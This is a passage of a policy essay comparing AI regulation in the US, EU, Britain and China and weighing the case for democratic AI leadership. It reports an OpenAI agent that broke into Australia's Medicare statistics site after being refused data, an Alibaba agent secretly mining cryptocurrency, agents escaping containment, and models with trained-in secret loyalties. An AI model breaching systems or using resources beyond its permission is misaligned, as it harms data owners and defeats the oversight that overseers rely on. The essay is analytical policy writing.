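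The White House's budget office issued the detailed rules that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and must review existing contracts, according to Government Executive (2025). Vendors can show compliance with training summaries, evaluation scores and ways for users to give feedback. CDO Magazine reports that agencies should not ask for sensitive technical data such as model weights. Vendors that don't comply could lose their contracts, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). The rules don't bind national security systems, though the memo encourages agencies to apply them there. They expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

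There is a reasonable case for the order. Governments expect civil servants to treat citizens alike whatever their politics, and could fairly expect the same of software that answers citizens' questions. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) says some models have sacrificed accuracy to ideologies such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). In 2024, for example, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers, and Google apologised. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' predicted votes with real parties' votes, and found that leading models were left-leaning or centrist and biased against right-conservative parties.

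The case against starts with the order's text, which calls for neutrality but singles out DEI as one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and names none from the right. A company that wants federal business could reasonably conclude that officials will punish one kind of bias more than another. Trump's later attack on Anthropic as "woke" gives little reason to expect that officials will apply the standard impartially.

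*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that political neutrality isn't well defined, so political bias can't be either. A model could try to be neutral by giving each party's position equal space, matching the average voter's views or following expert opinion. These approaches would often produce different answers, and choosing between them is itself a political decision.

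American law gives the government wide freedom to decide what it buys, so an agency can probably insist on a bland chatbot for its own website. It has less freedom to use funding to control what a company says elsewhere. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't require American aid groups to adopt its views on prostitution as a condition of funding. The order covers only federal purchases, but developers may not want to maintain separate versions of a model, so a rule for agencies could change the answers everyone else gets.

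So far the order looks milder in practice than its title. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) noted that the budget office's memo uses the word "woke" only when it names the order, and otherwise reads more like rules for high-risk contracts. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The ban covers only intentional bias, but much of the political lean that researchers find could come unintentionally from training text or raters' habits. To correct that lean, a developer would have to deliberately adjust the model's politics towards a midpoint that the company or the government would have to choose.

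## Do democracies bind their developers more tightly than China does?

Pan and Xu couldn't prove that Chinese regulation caused the refusals they found in Chinese models, but the rules give developers good reason to train models to refuse. China controls what public AI services say much more tightly than any democracy does. It has few binding rules on catastrophic risk, where the EU goes further. Three American states have at least passed laws requiring developers to disclose how they manage that risk.

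### Registration and content rules in China

China has no general AI law. Academics have drafted two, but neither has legal effect, and the government has instead regulated one technology at a time, as Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* explains. The main rules for chatbots took effect on 15 August 2023. According to AGORA's translation of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China.

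In China, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. In practice this covers most public chatbots. Officials test a model before they accept the filing, so the system works much like licensing. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, said that 302 services had registered by the end of 2024. An earlier draft of the rules would have made every provider apply for an assessment, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

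AI services in China must "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the nation's image. The law treats the provider as the producer of whatever its model generates. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model and tell the authorities. It must also report users who break the law and label generated images and video. Since September 2025, separate rules have required both visible labels and hidden labels in the file's metadata.

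A national standard, in force since 1 November 2025, helps officials judge the filings. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). It bars developers from training on a source if more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy". It also requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. The model must refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others.

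SB 53 has no comparable pass mark, because Californian developers choose their own thresholds. But Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, helped draft the standard that applies to them. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

### The July 2026 rules on human-like services

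On 15 July 2026, China began regulating AI companions and other services that imitate a human personality to offer continuing emotional interaction. Five agencies issued the rules, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The rules exclude work assistants, customer service and ordinary question-answering.

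Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the duties of companies that provide these services. A provider must assess the service's safety and send the report to provincial regulators before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that the provider has done this. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. If a user seems at risk of suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

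China requires companies to take precautions against harm before a service opens, whereas American states are suing OpenAI over similar harms after people have died. But China's list of prohibited content also includes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for challenging its account of history, so companies must follow the political rules as well as the child-safety ones.

The fines are at most about $30,000, even when a violation endangers life, so an order to shut the service down is the greater threat. In the final text, regulators also made some concessions to industry by dropping requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

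### Catastrophic risk and in-house models in China

The 2023 rules exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Latham & Watkins thinks the July rules probably also leave out internal use and research. A Chinese developer could therefore train a powerful model and run it in-house for months without registering it under either set of rules. If its agents escaped during a test, as OpenAI's did in July, these rules probably wouldn't apply, though general cybersecurity and criminal law might.

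China's new ethics rules cover research and development. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates the measures, which ten agencies issued in the spring. The leader of a project that may pose ethical risks must submit a technical plan, a risk assessment and an emergency plan to an ethics committee before starting. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, demand changes or reject it. Its criteria include whether people can control the system and intervene in its operation. The committee must usually review approved projects at least once a year and can suspend them.

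No American law on frontier AI requires approval before development starts. In China, the committee that reviews a project usually belongs to the company developing it, so Geopolitechs goes too far in comparing the process to the regulation of medicines. Government-organised experts must also examine three kinds of project, including models able to influence public opinion and highly autonomous systems that make decisions in dangerous settings. A project can skip the expert review if its registration already covers ethics, so the review may add little for an ordinary chatbot. The Chinese measures set no threshold for catastrophic harm.

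Other Chinese documents discuss catastrophic risk more directly, but they don't bind developers. The second version of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2025, says more about such risks and about open-source models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* concludes that a new article on AI in the Cybersecurity Law creates no new duties for developers. In March 2026, the new AI safety group at TC260, the main standards committee in this field, held its first meeting. Its chair called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). Chinese standards can later influence registration, so this work may come to matter more than its legal status suggests.

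### Britain's voluntary approach

Britain has no statute on frontier AI. Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill to introduce them. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

Britain relies on its AI Security Institute, which has tested frontier models since 2023. Companies give it access voluntarily. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not let it test models before release, though OpenAI and Anthropic did so later that year. The institute can publish what it finds, but it can't delay a release.

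Like China, Britain has stronger law on content. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In January 2026 Ofcom began investigating Elon Musk's platform X over sexualised images that people had made with Grok.

### Controlling developers and controlling the state

The dates below show when each rule took effect. For entries that describe the lack of a rule or a general condition, they show when the entry was current. The press freedom rankings come from Reporters Without Borders' 2025 index of 180 countries and territories.

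| | United States | EU | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before release | None; federal review is voluntary (June 2026) | None; Commission can restrict a released model (August 2026) | None; testing is voluntary (September 2026) | Assessment and filing for most public chatbots (August 2023) |
| Catastrophic-risk duties | No federal duty (November 2026); disclosure in California (January 2026) | Assess and mitigate systemic risks (August 2025) | None (September 2026) | None specific; general ethics review of research (spring 2026) |
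| AI incident reporting | Narrow class in California (January 2026) | Serious incidents (August 2025) | No AI-specific duty (September 2026) | Illegal content and illegal use (August 2023) |
| Independent courts | Yes (November 2026) | Yes, though weaker in some member states (November 2026) | Yes, but they can't strike down acts of Parliament (November 2026) | No; the Communist Party leads the courts (November 2026) |
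| Press freedom | 57th (2025) | From 2nd, Estonia, to 89th, Greece (2025) | 20th (2025) | 178th (2025) |
| Limits on the state's own use | Constitutional rights, but agencies can buy much personal data (November 2026) | Bans social scoring and restricts police face recognition; defence exempt (February 2025) | Judges must approve bulk surveillance warrants (2016 act) | Privacy law covers state bodies, with broad exceptions (November 2021) |

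The first three rows concern control over developers, and the last three concern control over the government. A country can be strong on one and weak on the other. China is strict about who may offer a chatbot to the public, but its citizens have little power over the officials who decide. In Britain, courts and newspapers can hold ministers to account, but frontier developers are almost free to decide which catastrophic risks to take.

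The Chinese state can also go well beyond its AI rules. In July 2021, Chinese regulators ordered app stores in China to remove the app of the ride-hailing company Didi, days after Didi had listed its shares in New York against their wishes. A year later they fined the company about $1.2 billion. In 2017, China's chief justice had publicly rejected judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea, so a company in Didi's position had little hope of overturning such an order in court.

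Anthropic, by contrast, could sue the US government, win one of its two cases and keep criticising officials in public. But companies have much less room to challenge American export controls.

Chinese companies influence policy, as the softer final rules suggest, but ordinary people have much less chance to do so if they think the rules endanger them or give the state too much power. They can't vote out the officials responsible, and a newspaper that investigated those officials would take a serious risk.

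### Safety practice at Chinese and Western developers

The leading American companies publish more about their safety work than their Chinese rivals. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025. DeepSeek was also missing from the second round of China's own industry commitments. Nationality doesn't fully explain the gap, though, since France's Mistral hasn't published its Seoul framework either, and the Future of Life Institute graded it below Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai.

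Some Chinese organisations take frontier risks seriously. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety group, published a detailed framework for managing those risks, along with test results. DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in *Nature* that September, eight months after releasing the model.

In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe what they saw at the July industry conference in Shanghai and disagree somewhat about how fast China's approach to AI safety is changing. Graylin found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, and that regulators still care most about politically sensitive content. Triolo thought Chinese thinking had matured a great deal in a year, and that testers such as the Shanghai laboratory had become technically strong. However, he found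 little public evidence that the laboratory, which also builds its own models, can demand a rival's model before release. The two accounts are compatible, since a research community can improve well before regulators or companies change what they do.

Several people told Graylin that American chip restrictions make Chinese labs less safe by leaving them fewer resources for testing. This could be true, but the labs want the chips anyway, and might use them to train larger models instead of doing more testing.

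The democracies also lack strong public testing bodies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions. Of the four governments in the table, only the EU can legally require access to a frontier model specifically to evaluate its risks. In China, a government think tank invites companies to register for its safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A developer that expects to do badly can presumably choose not to register.

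Nearly all the containment failures that developers disclosed in 2026 were at American companies. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. In at least one Chinese case, Alibaba researchers reported in a technical paper that an agent called ROME had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer during training and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

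Chinese developers may have had fewer such incidents, perhaps because they run fewer agents, but the lack of reports from them doesn't show that. Searching for incidents is expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was using about 7,000 processors, at more than $500,000 a day, to look for past incidents in its records. A lab short of chips would be reluctant to do the same, and no Chinese AI rule clearly requires such a search.

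Incidents are even harder to count when a developer publishes its model's weights, because anyone can then run the model on their own computers, where neither the developer nor the Chinese government can see what it does. *Red Lines* (2026), an American think tank's report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that publish the weights of capable systems.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

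On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was researching spending on medicines and lacked a public model's usual safeguards. When the site refused it some of the data, it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read non-public files, including internal program files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor".

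OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the agent's breach. It had documented the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity, but didn't report it until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare noticed the message the next day, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office didn't hear until 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email.

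Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach later that month. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Sam Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). An Australian committee has no practical way to compel someone in San Francisco to testify.

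The publicity seems to have had some effect. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now notify victims even before it fully understood an incident. It had recently told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI was under pressure in several countries by then, so the change can't be attributed to Australia alone. Faster notice is also a much smaller concession for a developer than giving up the training runs in which these incidents happen.

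In October the government was still considering whether the breach had violated Australian law. The federal Criminal Code covers people abroad who gain unauthorised access to data in Australia, but prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. They can prove a company's intent by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. American prosecutors generally lack this argument, but Australian prosecutors would still need evidence that OpenAI tolerated break-ins and was not merely careless about preventing them.

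Australia has other options against a foreign developer. It can refuse to buy the company's products, as it did in February 2025 when it banned DeepSeek from government devices over security concerns. It can also legislate. The government plans an AI safety law for 2027 and is considering mandatory incident reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The Straits Times notes that the government also wants American AI companies to invest in Australia, which may limit how strict the law becomes.

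China's 2023 rules let the authorities use "technical measures", which in practice means blocking, against foreign AI services that break the rules. Blocking is quicker than any remedy Australia has used so far. But Australia's system also exposed the government's own conduct. On 23 November, a minister released almost 100 pages of messages because a senator outside the governing party had asked for them. They show that an official at the Medicare agency had planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

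## Do democratic constraints justify a race for national leadership?

Democratic constraints are a good reason to want a democracy, rather than an authoritarian state, to have the most capable AI. They are a weaker reason to race for the lead, because a race puts pressure on those constraints, and a poor reason to deregulate. Politicians and companies often treat these three claims as one.

### The argument in full

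Few people spell out every step of the leadership argument, but it comes to this:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain great power over others.
2. Some country will lead.
3. In a liberal democracy, courts, elections, the press and the law check both the developers and the government.
4. The likeliest rival, China, lacks such checks.
5. The checks make misuse of AI less likely and let a country correct its mistakes.
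6. A liberal democracy should therefore lead.

Many supporters add that regulation slows developers down, so a democracy that wants to lead should regulate lightly. This claim is separate from the six steps. Someone could accept all six and still want strict rules, because they think either that good rules slow developers only a little or that safety is worth giving up part of a lead.

### Five versions

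Sam Altman opened a July 2024 *Washington Post* op-ed, excerpted in AllSides' *Who will control the future of AI?* (2024), with a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian states. "There is no third option," he wrote. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, lists the four things Altman wanted: better security, far more data centres and power plants, rules on AI exports and foreign investment, and international norms. Altman said little about restraining anyone. He credited the American political system with the country's lead because it had "empowered" companies, entrepreneurs and academics to build. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* describes an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself.

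Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a military case for national leadership in AI in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human scientist, to compress decades of military research into a few years. In the Gulf War of 1991, an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's defeated the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

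Aschenbrenner also says he believes in freedom because he doesn't know what the right values are. He prefers democracies because their institutions can find and correct errors, whereas a dictator with perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police could make an error permanent.

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies should secure a clear lead in AI, limit its rivals' access to chips, and share the benefits with countries that supported it. By January 2026, when he wrote *The Adolescence of Technology*, he was more worried about the coalition itself. That essay concerns AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his central demand is that democracies use such AI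 only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. The Decoder reports that he finds autonomous weapons a harder case and worries mainly that they would leave too few "fingers on the button". His later position therefore supports a democracy's lead only as long as its checks hold.

Anthropic, Amodei's company, turned the argument into a policy programme in *2028* (May 2026), which describes two possible futures. In the one Anthropic wants, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, and in the other they are only a few months ahead. To secure the larger lead, it wants the government to stop chip smuggling and Chinese labs' use of foreign data centres, punish companies that copy American models by training on their outputs, and promote exports of American AI. Anthropic also observes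 that authoritarian rulers have always needed human enforcers, whom AI could replace. It applies this to the Chinese Communist Party, but O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan saw the same danger in any government.

Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state under George W. Bush, argues that if AI goes wrong in a democracy, legislators will hold hearings and reporters will investigate, and that nobody can count on either in China. Her argument assumes less than the others because it requires only that somebody finds out what went wrong and can say so, not that leaders are wise or companies careful.

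### Would a lead last?

A country gains lasting power from AI only if its rivals can't quickly catch up. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doubts that any country can stay ahead for long. He cites a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers, on which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. Abiri attributes the narrowing to falling costs, openly published models, and researchers who take their expertise with them when they change employers.

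The leaderboard figures are old, and the MMLU figures were never very informative, because the gap between two models has to shrink as they approach the top of a test, even if one is much better at harder work. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more and expected America's advantage in chips to widen it. It cited an analysis that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would benefit from tighter controls on them, so its forecast deserves some suspicion, but China's shortage of chips is real, and Chinese executives complain about it too.

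Even a lead of a few months could matter at a critical time. Anthropic gives the example of its own model, Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to attack American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws.

Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could be decisive if AI begins to improve itself very quickly. This creates a difficulty for the rest of his argument, because courts and legislatures are slow. Anthropic waited more than six months for the appeals court to rule on its case. A government that gained military dominance within a few months could misuse it before a judge had finished hearing the first case. In another essay from 2026, Amodei worried that even early policy responses to AI were "at least a year out of step" with its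 progress.

If AI advances slowly, democratic checks have time to work, but rivals also have time to catch up. Leadership matters most if AI advances quickly, which is also when the checks help least. The argument for leadership is strongest at an intermediate pace, where a lead brings real power but only over several years.

### Is China in the same race?

Altman's "no third option" leaves out several possibilities. The leading countries could stay roughly level, agree on limits, or want different things from AI. Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. It describes a contest over adoption and exports as well as the best model, and says Beijing gives high priority to using AI throughout its economy and government. In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", which implies he didn't think China was racing for human-level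 AI at the time.

Chinese leaders talk as though they are competing. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and calling AI "a strategic technology" in April 2025. A government can also change its goals faster than its rivals can build data centres, so it makes sense for the United States to prepare for a Chinese effort that hasn't started.

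But a policy meant as insurance against a race could help start one, because other countries can see the preparation. If American officials announce that they're racing for decisive military superiority, they give Beijing a strong reason to join in, even if it had mainly wanted more productive factories.

### Could a democracy lose its checks?

In the United States, checks on developers are patchy and checks on the government are slow. Both could weaken if AI agents replace officials who might refuse an order. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, assumes that Americans will one day elect a would-be tyrant and wants institutions that could survive one. He warns that Americans "may never be free again" if the country automates its military and executive branch without also upgrading its checks.

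This could happen gradually, without anyone cancelling an election. To keep China from acquiring advanced AI, a government might first gather the frontier developers into a single secure project. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner expects something like this by 2027 or 2028. Secrecy rules would then stop most legislators, judges and reporters from learning what the models can do. Agencies would replace staff with AI agents to save money. A president could eventually watch opponents, direct the police and resist an election result with help from only a few loyal people. Each step before the last has a respectable justification.

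A company's leaders could also gain this kind of power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three warning signs: AI systems loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties trained into widely used models, and exclusive access to the most capable systems. Secret loyalties are especially dangerous because a government could buy and use such a model without knowing whom it served. Developers acknowledge the general problem. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) warns that a small group could hold most of the power in the future.

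Aschenbrenner replies, in a passage Dubach quotes, that American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years and through crazy technological revolutions". Institutions that survived a civil war and two world wars may well be tougher than their critics fear. But throughout that time, every president needed soldiers, clerks and police officers who could refuse orders, so the record provides little evidence of how the same institutions would perform without them.

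A better reply is that weak checks are better than none. Anthropic won a court case against its government, and in November 2026 voters gave the opposition control of Congress. A country where these things can happen also has a chance to write new safeguards before it automates its government. It could require several officials to approve the most sensitive uses of AI, for example, or give courts and legislators their own experts with access to the models. This is a good reason to prefer that a democracy leads, but only if it adopts such safeguards in time.

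### Whom do the checks protect?

Rice's argument from exposure has faced at least one hard test. In March 2013, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate hearing that the National Security Agency did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later, newspapers published documents from the contractor Edward Snowden showing that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended that programme in 2015.

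Exposure eventually worked, as Rice would expect, and it is hard to imagine the same thing happening in China. But the programme had been running since 2001, the hearing had produced a false answer, and the reporting depended on one man who was willing to live in exile. If AI agents did the work of contractors, there might be nobody to do what he did.

The reform also mostly protected Americans. The agency went on collecting the communications of foreigners, who had no vote on the matter. Most of the people an American-led AI would affect also live outside the United States. An American president answers to voters who may care little about a strike or a surveillance programme on another continent, and Australians can't vote on how OpenAI tests the agents that break into their government's websites.

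Supporters of American leadership can answer that people abroad still benefit from American courts and newspapers, and that they would have even less influence over Beijing. Both points are fair, but they don't show that one country should dominate. People with no vote in either country might reasonably prefer that neither did.

### Would Chinese-led AI be worse?

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay criticising Amodei, argues that he should judge China's danger to other countries by whether it is aggressive abroad. Whether it is autocratic, the essay says, only describes how it treats its own people. The essay points out that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from AI-enabled repression, and argues that there is no clear reason why this should frighten the United States.

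The distinction is useful, and the historical record doesn't entirely favour the United States. China has not fought a major war since 1979, while the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 with the approval of an elected Congress and with a free press reporting on it. But repression at home does affect people abroad. Anthropic says that China's exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats in other countries stifle dissent, and that the Chinese government already uses AI to hack foreign companies and agencies. China also claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. AI that made an invasion easier would be a threat well beyond China's present borders.

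Anthropic also points out that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It cites one of CAISI's tests for the US government, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This suggests that Chinese labs are less careful now, but it is weaker evidence about how they would behave with more chips and a lead to protect. American labs have had safety problems too, and in the summer of 2026 they disclosed break-ins by their own agents.

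ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of taking its beliefs about China on faith and being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. The charge is harsh, since Anthropic cites a good deal of evidence, but the company reaches its conclusion without much attention to how an American government might abuse a lead in AI.

The answer depends partly on who is asking. Chinese-led AI would very probably be worse than American-led AI for Chinese dissidents, Uyghurs and people in Taiwan, and its mistakes would be harder to correct. An Iranian might see less difference between the two. This is a stronger case against Chinese dominance than for American dominance, because a rough balance between the two countries would also prevent Chinese dominance.

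Even if China is much more likely than a democracy to abuse a lead in AI, that difference justifies only a limited amount of added risk from racing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing raises the chance that a democracy leads from 70% to 85%, and that China leads otherwise. Suppose also that a democracy in the lead has a 10% chance of seriously abusing AI, and China a 40% chance. Without a race, the overall chance of serious abuse is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40%, or 19%. With a race, it is 0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 40%, or 14.5%, a reduction of 4.5 percentage points. If haste raises the chance of an equally bad accident by more than that, the race does more harm than good.

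### Does the race weaken the checks that justify it?

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of giving up safety rules to gain speed, which he sums up as winning first and tidying up later. The policy makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first makes a country safer despite the dangers of rushing.

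Politicians and companies cite the race as a reason not to regulate. Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could hurt American competitiveness and national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Abiri sees a narrower version of this argument in Beijing's decision to soften its draft chatbot rules in 2023. He also thinks that each power avoids binding international limits for fear that they would restrain it more than its rival.

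Anthropic agrees with part of this. It says a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate. Its solution is a lead large enough that the race is no longer close, achieved mostly by slowing China down through controls on chips and copying. Those controls don't require weaker safety rules at home. This is a good but incomplete answer to Abiri, because a government that fears losing a lead may be as reluctant to regulate as one fighting to gain it.

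The objection is most damaging to the claim that regulation should be light. If a democracy deserves to lead because it holds its developers and government in check, it loses that justification when it drops those checks to stay ahead. Supporters of light regulation can reply that courts, elections and the press would still limit the government even if developers had more freedom. That is partly true, but appeals to national security weaken the limits on government too, as the D.C. Circuit showed when it gave the military the benefit of the doubt over Anthropic during a war. Restoring the checks later may also be difficult, because by then the developers will be richer and the lead may still look fragile.

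Abiri's evidence that regulation causes little delay is uneven. He notes that the median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, and that a British scheme for trying out financial products under supervision cut authorisation times by 40%. Both figures compare one form of regulation with another, not with no regulation. He also acknowledges that the Dodd-Frank Act, America's main banking reform after the 2008 crisis, increased banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months.

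His more modest conclusion, that the kind of regulation matters more than the amount, is easier to accept. Publishing a safety framework delays nothing. If the developer couldn't do other work at the same time, a two-week test before release would use up about 4% of a 12-month lead, and a six-month licensing process would use up half. People who cite China as a reason to oppose every AI rule ignore these differences.

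### How two countries can both end up deregulating

Two governments can each act sensibly and reach a result that neither wants. Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to regulate frontier AI, using these invented payoffs:

- If both regulate, each gets 6.
- A country that deregulates alone gains 4 by pulling ahead, and the other loses 3 by falling behind.
- Each country that deregulates also increases the risk of a disaster, which costs both countries 2.

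| | B regulates | B deregulates |
|---|---|---|
| **A regulates** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **A deregulates** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by deregulating whether it expects B to regulate (8 instead of 6) or to deregulate (2 instead of 1). B reasons the same way, so both deregulate and get 2, although each would get 6 if both regulated. A promise to regulate isn't enough, because each side gains by breaking it, as with a pause among companies.

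Suppose rivals catch up within months, as Abiri expects, so that pulling ahead is worth only 1 and a country that deregulates alone gets 5 instead of 8. If A expects B to regulate, A will regulate too, because 6 is more than 5. If A expects B to deregulate, it will still deregulate. Both countries could therefore end up regulating or both deregulating, depending largely on trust, and inspections could be enough to get both to regulate. If falling behind also reduced a country's payoff by only 1, a country that regulated alone would get 3, more than the 2 it would get by deregulating. Each would then regulate whatever the other did.

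The choice therefore depends on how long a lead lasts, or on how long governments think it lasts. Two governments that overestimate it could both deregulate unnecessarily. The example also omits that countries make this choice repeatedly, so fear of retaliation next year can deter them from deregulating this year. Regulation may also disadvantage some countries more than others. The EU adopted binding rules while Washington did not, which would be a mistake under the first set of numbers but could be sensible under the last.

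### Using a lead to buy time

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both think a lead allows more caution. Aschenbrenner would give up part of it, for example by delaying six months at a critical point to make sure people can control the new systems. A country with a 24-month lead would still be 18 months ahead after such a delay, while one with a two-month lead would be four months behind.

The calculation treats the United States as a single developer, but the country has several. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because of what competitors might do, and its closest competitors are American. A two-year lead over China gives none of them time to spare if the others are only weeks behind. They have to be made to slow down together, and the government is the obvious body to do that, through regulation. A national lead can let the government impose strict rules without the country falling behind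 China, but the rules are still necessary.

A government that has worked hard to gain a lead may also be unwilling to use it to slow down. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amodei's September essay described the perceived need to stay ahead of China as a limit on how far democracies can slow down. He may be right about the politics, but a lead provides no extra safety if the government is never willing to use it this way.

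### Verified limits

The United States and China could instead agree to limit frontier development and let each other verify compliance. Aschenbrenner calls this "fanciful". He argues that if being months behind means being permanently behind, each side will fear that the other is about to break out of the agreement, and so will be tempted to break out first. This situation corresponds to the table above with its original numbers.

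Belfield proposes two institutions that would change those numbers. An international agency would certify that countries regulate frontier AI properly, as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear programmes, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. A country that deregulated alone would lose the chips it needed to pull ahead. The chip supply chain is unusually suited to this because only one to three companies can carry out many of its steps, whereas the nuclear goods that governments control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. To look for secret training runs, auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips and investigate those that were too busy to respond in time.

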